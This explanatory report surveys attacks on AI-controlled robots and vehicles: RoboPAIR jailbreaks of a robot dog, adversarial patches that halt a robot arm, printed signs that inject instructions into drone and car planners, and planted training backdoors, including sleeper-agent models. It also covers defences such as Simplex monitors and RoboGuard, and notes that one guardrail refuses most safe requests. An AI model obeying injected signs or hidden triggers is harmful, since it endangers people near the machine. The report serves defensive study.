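| A service that outsiders could reach | The Jeep's head unit, over Sprint's network | The Go1's tunnel |
| No check on who owns the machine | Kia's dealer site | DJI's message server, Unitree's cloud |
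| Quickest repair | About two hours, on two carmakers' servers | Two days, to revoke the Go1's key |
| Slowest repair | 18 months, for KARR | UniPwn, still open nearly five months after the first report |

How quickly a flaw gets fixed depends more on where it is than on the kind of machine. Companies fixed flaws in their servers within hours or weeks, while flaws in the machines themselves stayed open for months. Vacuum makers were faster than most carmakers because their products install updates without the owner's help.

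The largest difference is that a car usually has someone in it. When Valasek and Miller disabled the Jeep's transmission, Greenberg knew at once, and he eventually rolled it down an exit ramp off the motorway. Swenson discovered his intruder because he was at home and happened to open the app. An owner who was out might never have known. The passengers in Wuhan noticed immediately, but they had no controls.

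A button that cuts power to an indoor robot's motors can replace some of what a driver does, if someone is close enough to press it and no software can override it. A humanoid may fall over when it loses power, but that is better than letting it keep walking with its collision detection switched off. On a motorway or an overpass, the same button would leave a taxi stopped in traffic, as the fault in Wuhan did.

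## Attacks on the model that makes the decisions

The intruders who took over vacuum cleaners and robot dogs got in through ordinary software, by exploiting keys, passwords and servers. When a learned model chooses a machine's actions, an attacker may not need any of these, because the model acts on the images, sound or text it receives. A printed sign in front of the camera can change what the machine does even if every password is secret and every internal message comes from the right sender.

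How far an attacker can get this way depends on how much the model decides. Barez points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the humanoid robot that beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane. A robot like that makes few decisions that an attacker could influence. Other robots use a language model as a planner, which takes in an instruction, often with a camera image, and writes a list of steps for conventional software to carry out. A vision-language-action model decides more, because it produces the movements itself. For a robot arm, each output is typically seven numbers: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn and one for the gripper. The model then takes in a new image and produces the next seven, and this cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times in one task.

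### Four routes to the model

| Route | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered objects | Puts a pattern in view that makes the model misperceive the scene | A spot the camera can see, and usually a similar model to practise on |
| Malicious instructions (jailbreaking) | Words a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it | A chance to speak or write to the machine |
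| Prompt injection through the surroundings | Puts readable text in view, which the model treats as an instruction | A spot the camera can see |
| Planted triggers (backdoors) | Trains the model to misbehave when a chosen signal appears | Access to the training or its data, and later a way to present the signal |

An altered object and a written sign may both be sheets of paper. The pattern on the altered object exploits how a model turns pixels into numbers and may mean nothing to a person, while the sign works because the model can read. A jailbreak and the planted trigger for a backdoor can both arrive in a spoken request. *StepTrigger* (2026) distinguishes the two attacks by when the attacker interferes. A jailbreak manipulates the model's input while it is in use, whereas a backdoor is already in the model and has no effect until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests may miss it.

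Jailbreaking a robot also differs from jailbreaking a chatbot. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes models that refuse a harmful command in words but still write the plan for carrying it out. A filter that checks only the verbal reply would not stop the robot from acting on that plan.

### From road signs to robot dogs

The first physical attacks on learned models targeted perception. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign. In 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues showed that a patch resembling dirt on the road could mislead automated lane-centring systems, including openpilot's, the driver-assistance system that Hogan and Melching wanted to connect to their Toyota. Each attack corrupted one reading, either the type of sign or the car's position in the lane, and the rest of the software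 then acted correctly on that false reading.

Language models made it possible for attackers to ask a robot for whole actions. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches automatically for requests a robot will accept. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third scores whether the robot can execute the commands in it. The first model uses both scores to write a better request, for up to ten rounds. The team chose seven harmful actions for each of three systems and tried each action five times.

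| System | Attacker's knowledge | Direct requests that worked | RoboPAIR requests that worked | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Dolphins driving model | Complete | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | None, only written driving plans |
| Clearpath Jackal wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Partial | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot executed the planner's commands |
| Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Voice access only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot dog moved |

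The attack required little skill. When the Go2 refused a direct request, the researchers asked again with fewer details about the situation, which worked in 34 of 35 attempts. They could also make the robot switch off its obstacle avoidance, because its programming interface offered that function.

The harm was staged. For example, the Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking forward one metre and sitting down. The same movement can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the robot is carrying and who is in front of it. Robey and colleagues argue that this makes a robot harder to align than a chatbot.

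Even when a model accepts a harmful request, the robot may fail to carry it out. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues gave such requests to a Llama model that controlled a simulated robot. When they broke each request into harmless-looking steps, the model accepted far more of them. The robot carried out considerably fewer than the model accepted, partly because some steps didn't fit what it could do. *JailWAM* (2026) extended jailbreaking to newer models that generate movements directly, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. Its instructions caused unsafe behaviour in several models with different designs, but only in simulation.

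### Printed patterns that stop a robot arm

An adversarial patch is a small picture designed to make the model choose the movement an attacker wants. To make one, the attacker pastes a picture into many camera images and compares the movement the model chooses with the desired one. A program then adjusts the picture to reduce the difference. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the best adjustment, while one without a copy has to try many variations and observe the resulting movements.

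In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on two openly available vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Their patches look like ordinary pictures, unlike the noisy patterns of earlier work. In simulation, OpenVLA failed its task in every run when the attacker had a copy of the model, and in 86.0% of runs when the attacker could only observe its actions. π0-FAST failed every run in both cases.

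These rates need a correction, because "success" here means only that the robot failed its task. OpenVLA also failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with a harmless one. If *A* is the failure rate under attack and *B* the rate with a harmless patch, the attack spoiled roughly

(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. For the 86.0% result, this is 0.465 / 0.605, or about 77%. An older method that also needed no copy of the model scored 42.3%, which sounds substantial but by the same calculation spoiled only about 5%.

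In the most revealing test, researchers placed the printed paper patch in view of a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket, and the arm stopped. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Another version of the attack made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have. These were demonstrations on one arm, so they don't establish a success rate.

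At the default setting, an attacker who can only observe actions needs 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, about 205,000 in all, to produce one patch. Most owners would notice a stranger sending that many queries to their robot, so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the model to practise on. Developers usually build a robot's model by adapting a public one already trained on images and text, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) shows that an attacker may need only that public model. Robots from different companies may therefore share a weakness, as cars do when their makers buy the same part.

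*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) suggests why one patch can work on many tasks. The researchers compared the model's internal representation of the scene with and without a patch and found that the patch distorted the model's perception of the robot itself, as if a second, "phantom" robot were in the picture. This effect may carry over between tasks because the robot's arm is always there, even when the objects on the table change.

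The attacker also doesn't need to know how a task will unfold. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes patches that an attacker designs after seeing only the beginning of a task. These patches disrupted long tasks in simulation and on real robots.

### Written signs that redirect drones and cars

A written sign can be more precise than a patch because its words can name the decision the attacker wants. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a language model to propose short phrases, tested them on sets of images, and then adjusted features such as the colours of the lettering and background. The attacker could query the target model and knew its task and built-in instructions, but had no access to its internal workings. The targets were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

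The table shows how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted when tested on images the attacker had not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a particular police car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
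| Choosing a car's next action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic car, printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robotic car, printed sign beside its path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The last two rows come from real hardware, but they count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The team also simulated complete flights, in which the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign called the other roof safe, the drone landed among debris in 92% of runs.

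A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with well-chosen words in plain colours 26% of the time, and signs with badly chosen words in the best colours 6% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the sign a machine is following.

In one of the robotic car tests, GPT-4o detected the obstacle and recognised that driving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that driving forward was safe.

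Plain notes can work too. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They sent the photographs to three models but did not run the arm. The notes produced the result the attacker wanted in 27.0% of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Ordinary labels and a friendly note with no instruction never changed the result. The most effective notes were written as if they came from someone in authority, and these succeeded in 57% to 80% of attempts on GPT-4o and Gemini.

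The success rate is roughly the product of two probabilities, that the model mentions the note in its reasoning and that it then obeys:

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys a note it has mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have similar totals because Gemini notices more of the notes but also rejects more of them. Improving GPT-4o's reading without changing its judgment would make it easier to attack.

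GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these rates may not hold for models released in late 2026. The rates for newer models could be higher or lower, because those models may be better both at reading a distant sign and at recognising that the sign has no authority.

A robot can't ignore all text, because some of it matters. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers asked a real robot arm with a GPT-4o planner to put a toy in a box. The model ignored a handwritten warning that the toy's paint was wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words on a nearby picture. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) proposes a set of signs to show robots which objects they may handle and where to charge. If robots come to rely on such signs, forging them will be more useful to an attacker.

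### Triggers planted in training

Most companies adapt a public model for their robots, buy training data or pay another firm to do the training, instead of training a model from scratch themselves. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to plant a trigger. If the company then signs the model with the trigger in it and sends it to its robots, the signature will still be valid.

*BadVLA* (2025) shows how an attacker can hide such a trigger. The attacker has full access to the model and controls its training, which has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the image-processing part of the model to represent scenes containing the trigger very differently from other scenes, while representing ordinary scenes almost as before. In the second, the attacker freezes that part and trains the rest on clean examples only. The rest of the model never learns to handle the altered representations,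 so the robot moves erratically when the trigger appears.

The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The study scores an attack by combining the damage it does with how well it hides:

score = (1 − *T* / *T*₀) × (*C* / *C*₀).

*T* and *C* are the altered model's task success rates with and without the trigger in view, and *T*₀ and *C*₀ are the same rates for the original model. In one set of tasks, the altered model never succeeded with the trigger in view but succeeded 95.0% of the time without it, compared with 96.7% for the original. The score is therefore 95.0 / 96.7, or 98.2%. The three triggers' average scores on OpenVLA ranged from 96% to 98%, all in simulation. The attacker could make the robot fail but could not choose what it did instead.

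*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems in which many robots share a language model on a central server. Each robot has a small set of extra parameters that adapts the model to its work. The attacker supplies the training data for those parameters, or does the training, without touching the robot or the central model. A made-up trigger word in a request then makes the model produce a harmful plan chosen by the attacker. Across seven openly available models, the trigger words worked 97% to 100% of the time, and the models' answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

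These percentages count written plans. The team's only physical evidence was one demonstration, in which a real robot arm followed a harmful plan using a toy knife and a toy hand. The team did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and it left the main language model unaltered, although *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) opens with those three products and describes trigger words inserted into language models.

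A badly made backdoor is easier to detect because words other than its trigger can activate it. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%.

Some newer triggers don't need an unusual word or object. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a robot arm's starting position, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary features of a room, such as an open drawer, as triggers. Both attacks worked in simulation and on real robot arms. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), Yang hid a backdoor in the instructions of robots controlled by language models. A rare sequence of the robot's own past actions triggers it and makes the robot stop or collide. This attack worked almost every time, but only in simulation.

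Attackers have also gained more control over the result. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) distinguishes attacks that only disrupt a robot from those that steer it along a chosen path. Its method achieved the second kind by altering only 1% of the training examples, and it sustained control of a real robot's path in trials. A company that collects demonstrations from many contributors would have difficulty finding one bad example in a hundred.

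### When misleading a machine amounts to takeover

In all four routes, the attacker doesn't have to touch the machine during the attack, which meets one condition for remote takeover. It is less clear whether the attacker is giving the machine commands, because some of the highest success rates measure only how often the machine fails.

| Experiment | What the attacker could choose | Did a real machine move? |
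|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | Any combination of the robot's available actions | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | One action per patch, such as stopping | Yes |
| Burbano and colleagues | One decision per sign | No, simulated flight and decisions on photographs |
| *BadVLA* | When the robot fails | No |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | A plan fixed during training | Yes, in one demonstration |
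| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | A path fixed during training | Yes |

The Go2 comes closest to full takeover, because the attacker could ask for one action, watch the result and ask for another. But the attacker had been allowed to talk to the robot. This is misuse if the attacker owns the robot, but takeover if the attacker is a stranger in a shopping centre, because the operator has authorised the conversation but not the harmful act.

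A patch or sign gives an attacker much less control than false satellite signals, which the attacker can keep adjusting as a ship moves. The patch on the Franka arm could stop it repeatedly, which is far less than guiding it to a place the attacker chose. A printed sign stays the same, but Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards. Such a display would also let the attacker change the message in response to what the machine does, though their experiments didn't test this.

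Even one command may require many wrong decisions in a row. If a sign works on each decision with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent, it works *n* times in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. The probability of ten successes in a row is about 35% if *p* is 90%, and about 0.1% if *p* is 50%. The real figure is probably higher, because consecutive images look alike and a sign that works on one is likely to work on the next. The simulated drone, which kept receiving new images as it flew, still went to the wrong roof in 92% of runs. Some harm requires only one wrong decision, such as driving onto a crossing while people are on it.

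Critics also doubt that attacks shown in the laboratory work in ordinary conditions, and the effect of distance supports their doubt. The share of an image that a patch fills falls with the square of its distance from the camera, so a sheet that fills 5% at one metre fills only 1.25% at two. In simulations by Han and colleagues, the robot failed in 99% of runs when the patch covered 5% of the image and in 77% when it covered 2%. Patches covering 1% or less had only a modest effect. Han and colleagues did not move a printed patch away from the camera, but their figures suggest that doubling the distance could ruin an attack. The attacker could use a larger sheet, but people would be more likely to notice it.

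A change of scene can matter as much. Signs that Burbano and colleagues designed for a single view worked 84% of the time on that view and 48% on new ones. But signs designed for many views were nearly as effective on new views with GPT-4o, and the printed ones worked in both good and poor light. On InternVL, the police-car sign's success rate fell from 93% to 67% on new images, so how well an attack works in new scenes depends on the model as well as the sign.

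A second sensor helps against some of these attacks. A robot arm's joint-angle sensors could expose a phantom arm in the camera image, and a laser scanner can detect an obstacle that a patch has hidden from the camera. Neither shows whether a sign has any authority. GPT-4o had already identified the danger of a collision when it instructed the robotic car to proceed, so another sensor reporting the same obstacle might not have changed its decision.

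None of these experiments reached level 4 on the scale of outcomes, the command of a whole fleet. A sign affects only the machines that pass it. A planted trigger could be in every robot that uses the same model, but the attacker would still have to give each one the signal. Someone who could insert a trigger word into requests for the whole fleet would probably have enough access to its backend to send commands directly. If the trigger responds to something ordinary, such as an open drawer, the attacker doesn't have to supply the signal but can't choose when the trigger goes off.

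## Which defences carry over to machines controlled by AI

A robot that runs on a learned model still has passwords, radios, servers and an update channel, and intruders have so far mostly used those to get in. The defences that engineers developed for cars therefore apply to it too. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine cyber security agencies from seven countries wrote for operators of industrial plant, likewise says that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. It adds that these systems also face risks of their own, such as prompt injection.

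### What the older defences would protect

| Defence | What it would protect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The model and the motors, from an intruder in the phone app or the Wi-Fi | A sign or patch in front of the camera |
| Authenticated commands | The machine, from strangers who send it requests or movements | A harmful request from an authorised user |
| Signed updates that include the model | The model, from alteration on its way to the machine | A trigger planted before the company signed the model |
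| Controlled access to training data | The training, from outsiders who want to plant a trigger | Weaknesses that a model also learns from honest data |

Separation and authentication need little new engineering. An ownership check on every request would have fixed the flaws in DJI's and Unitree's servers, whatever software controlled the machines. Signing and access control have to cover more than they do in a conventional car, starting with the AI model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. If a company signs a robot's program but not the file of weights, an intruder can change the robot's behaviour by altering the weights alone. SecurityWeek warns that someone could use this to disrupt a factory without stealing anything. A signature check at every start-up would catch the change, but many car control units don't make that check even on their much smaller files.

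Thieves can't command a robot with a stolen copy of its weights, but they can use the copy to design adversarial patches without sending the robot a huge number of queries. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security against weight theft. It deals with the largest online models, whose files run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or prevent. A robot's model can be far smaller. OpenVLA's roughly seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which a fast office network can copy in about two minutes.

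A robot that carries its model on board is an exception to a later RAND report's claim that weights "can be centralized and secured", because the buyer can take the robot apart, as Hogan and Melching did with a Toyota steering unit. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key in a protected chip would make them harder to steal. Encryption would help less if the company had adapted a public model, because attackers could practise on that model instead.

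A company can record who supplied each training file and store a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals later tampering, but if a contributor supplies a demonstration that is already malicious, its fingerprint will still be valid.

### Where the comparison breaks down

After researchers found a memory error in a car's telematics unit, engineers could locate the faulty line of code, correct it and confirm that the attack no longer worked. They can't fix a weakness that a model learned in training this way, because no single line of code causes it. The company can retrain the model on examples of the attack, but the model may learn to resist only those examples, and the attacker can search for new ones. Retraining can also change how the machine behaves in other situations, so the company has to repeat its tests.

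A planted trigger can survive retraining. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. These were text models, so the result doesn't show how often retraining would fail on a robot arm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, cites methods for making a robot's model unlearn a behaviour and for blocking triggers while it runs. Either could help, but a company would still have to know which behaviour or trigger to look for.

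Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, the database error that gave access to Spireon's administration site. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the database its commands separately from the visitor's text. A language model has no equivalent defence, because it receives the operator's instruction and the words on a sign as one stream of input, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words have authority. Authenticating the camera doesn't help, because the camera really did record the sign.

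Drivers and pilots have often been the last defence, but many robots and driverless taxis have neither. Remote staff can't fully replace them, because one person may support dozens of cars.

Finally, makers of different machines may build on the same public model, so one attack may work on all of them. A second copy of the model wouldn't help as a backup, because the same sign would work on both copies. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general and recommends backups that use different methods or different sensors.

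### Limits outside the model

Engineers had a way of using software they couldn't verify long before language models. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture with colleagues in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. In a robot, this is the learned model.
2. The safe controller is simple enough to verify and can do little more than keep the machine out of danger.
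3. The runtime monitor checks the state of the machine and decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

Sha writes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor should reject any command that might put the machine in a state from which the safe controller couldn't recover it, and allow the rest. The monitor doesn't need to know whether a command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the simpler one could take over.

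A wheeled warehouse robot shows how this works in numbers. Its learned model proposes a speed several times a second. A separate controller, with its own laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest person and either passes the proposal to the motors or reduces it. If the robot is moving at speed *v*, takes a time *T* to react and then slows at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v* × *T* + *v*² / (2*a*)

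to stop. The first term is the reaction distance and the second the braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres.

The person may also be walking towards the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, explain the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It allows for a person who approaches at 1.6 metres per second for as long as the robot takes to react and brake. With a margin *m* for measurement errors and for how far an arm can reach before the scanner detects it, the distance becomes

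*S* = *v* × *T* + *v*² / (2*a*) + 1.6 × (*T* + *v* / *a*) + *m*.

The table uses the same robot and a margin of 0.3 metres.

| Robot's speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Person's approach | Total with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.06 m | 0.88 m | 1.39 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 1.28 m | 2.13 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.56 m | 1.68 m | 2.99 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 2.08 m | 3.98 m |

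Suppose the model commands a speed of 2 metres per second while someone is 3 metres away. The robot needs almost 4 metres of separation at that speed, so the controller limits it to 1.5 metres per second. If the person comes within about 0.8 metres, the controller keeps the robot still. A forged sign saying that the aisle is empty doesn't change the speed limit, because the controller doesn't use signs as input.

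These figures must cover the worst case. If a heavy load halved the braking rate, the distance needed at 2 metres per second would rise to about 6.6 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the reaction time must also include the longest time the software could take, which is hard to guarantee if a neural network does the sensing.

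Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a similar design on a real rover in a corridor. One computer ran two isolated systems. The first had the neural network, the camera and an internet connection. The second had the laser scanner and the motors, but no internet connection. As the rover approached an obstacle, the second system capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the speeds the network could request, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover swayed more, but the second system still enforced the caps and the rover finished the course.

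Nesti and colleagues concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack. Nobody tried to break from the first system into the second, as Valasek and Miller did on the Jeep. That matters because Sha's first condition for Simplex is that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. The rover's safe system also had drawbacks. It used two processor cores and its own connections, and the researchers had to shorten the rover's side safety distances because longer ones would have kept stopping it in a two-metre-wide corridor.

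Later work applies the idea to models that take instructions in words. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes 18 runs of a real robot with a safety shield, which changed 7.8% of the robot's steps. The robot had no collisions with the shield on and a collision rate of 27.8% with it off, and it completed 61.1% of its tasks either way. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15%. The runs also did not include an attacker. *VLSA* (2025) adds a similar layer to a vision-language-action model, which changes unsafe movements as little as possible. The robot finished more tasks with this layer because it hit fewer obstacles.

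Complex machines may not have a backup that anyone can verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification with checks during operation. Before accepting a new command, a monitor confirms that the machine would still have a safe fallback plan afterwards. If the monitor can't confirm this, the machine follows the last plan that passed the check. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

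### RoboGuard and later tests

A speed limit doesn't take a robot's purpose into account, so it would have allowed the robot dog's staged bomb delivery, which was only a short walk. To block such a plan, a guard has to assess what the robot is doing and where.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans in two stages. Its designers first write general rules, such as not to harm anyone. In the first stage, a second language model, which is not given the user's request, uses the robot's map of its surroundings to turn each rule into a precise condition, such as "never enter region 2". In the second, a conventional program checks the planned steps against these conditions and replaces the plan if it breaks one. This program always enforces the conditions correctly, so RoboGuard fails only when the second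 model produces the wrong ones. In some tests, for example, that model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of RoboPAIR's jailbreaks from 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed every safe task in the test.

Independent tests were less favourable. *RoboJailBench* (2026) tested a newer model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and counted how often it agreed to a harmful request about a still picture. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran robots in simulated homes and counted how often harm followed. The table compares the results for RoboPAIR.

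| Test | What it counted | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | Successful jailbreaks | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, real wheeled robot | Successful jailbreaks | 100% | 0% |
| *RoboJailBench*, its own pictures | Harmful requests accepted | 81.1% | 31.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated homes | Harm done | 49.7% | 29.4% |

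The three tests used different tasks and measures, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but RoboGuard clearly prevented less outside the setting its designers had chosen. It needs an accurate map of the surroundings, which the *RoboJailBench* researchers had to supply as best they could. *RoboJailBench* also found that RoboGuard sometimes lost words such as "violently" when it translated a request into robot commands. Another attack, which describes the harmful act in innocent terms, succeeded 94.4% of the time with or without RoboGuard.

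Wang and colleagues tested five other guardrails on 300 harmful and 300 safe household instructions, with GPT-4o as the planner. The table shows four of them, each given only text. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, which read the whole plan in this test. RoboSafe uses a language model to check every action.

| Guardrail | Attacks interrupted | Safe requests interrupted | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
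|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 55.6% | 21.7% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 62.0% | 31.1% | 19.6% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but barely distinguished attacks from ordinary requests. A program that refused nine requests in ten at random would have prevented about as much harm. Llama Guard did better when it read only the request, before any planning. It then interrupted 60.0% of attacks and 2.7% of safe requests, but 20.1% of attacks still caused harm.

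Llama Guard did worse when it was also shown the camera image, interrupting only 45.5% of attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary home makes a dangerous request look harmless. Guardrails also slowed safe tasks, which took 2.8 times as long with RoboGuard and 4.5 times as long with RoboSafe. That is too slow for a machine that has to brake for a pedestrian. A robot that works near people therefore needs a fast physical limit as well as a slower check on its plans, and on these figures that check will miss some attacks.

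### When stopping is the wrong answer

Most of these designs need a safe action to fall back on when the monitor rejects a command. A warehouse robot or the rover in the corridor can usually just stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground by having a safe controller roll the aircraft and pull up. Stopping a driverless taxi is safe at the kerb but dangerous in a tunnel.

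Supporters of emergency stops argue that a simple action is the easiest to verify and works even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. But an attacker may want the machine to stop. Nesti and colleagues stopped their own rover by throwing a cardboard box in front of it, and a vandal could do the same. A stop command sent to a whole fleet could cause stoppages like those in San Francisco and Wuhan.

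The same dispute extends to how machines restart. In traditional Simplex designs, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, so a single false alarm can put the machine out of service. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to return control to the learned controller and retrain it after a mistake. An automatic return limits the damage from false alarms, but it could also put a machine back into service while an intruder still controls the model. Requiring a person's approval prevents this but takes time. If each car took three minutes, Waymo's 70 or so agents would need more than two hours to restart 3,000 cars.

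CISA and its partner agencies ask for AI systems that "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", which rules out a universal stop command. A stop button on the machine is much harder to abuse than a stop command sent over the network, because an attacker has to physically reach each machine to press it. Operators may still need to remotely stop a taxi with nobody on board, but they can limit how many vehicles one account can stop at once.

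### Fewer remote functions, or faster repairs

An attacker can't misuse a function that doesn't exist, which is why access to carmakers' servers did not let researchers drive the cars. This suggests that machines that can do great harm should accept as few outside commands as possible. The agencies' guidance similarly advises operators of industrial plants to send data out to an AI system instead of giving the system permanent access, and to ask suppliers whether a product works without a constant connection. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

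However, cutting off remote access to a machine also prevents anyone from repairing it remotely. Tesla repaired its cars far faster over the air than Fiat Chrysler did with USB sticks. The same guidance also calls for regular updates and patches. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can fetch signed software at a time its operator chooses without accepting remote orders to move. A chemical plant has staff who can install an update by hand, but a household robot usually doesn't, so it has more need of remote updates.

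Software updates are a weaker defence for learned models, because an update may not remove what the model has learned. A company can still respond quickly by tightening the limits in the separate controller, for example by lowering the robot's top speed until it has a better model. But anyone who took over the update channel could loosen the limits just as quickly. Loosening them should therefore require something a remote intruder can't do, such as turning a key on the machine.
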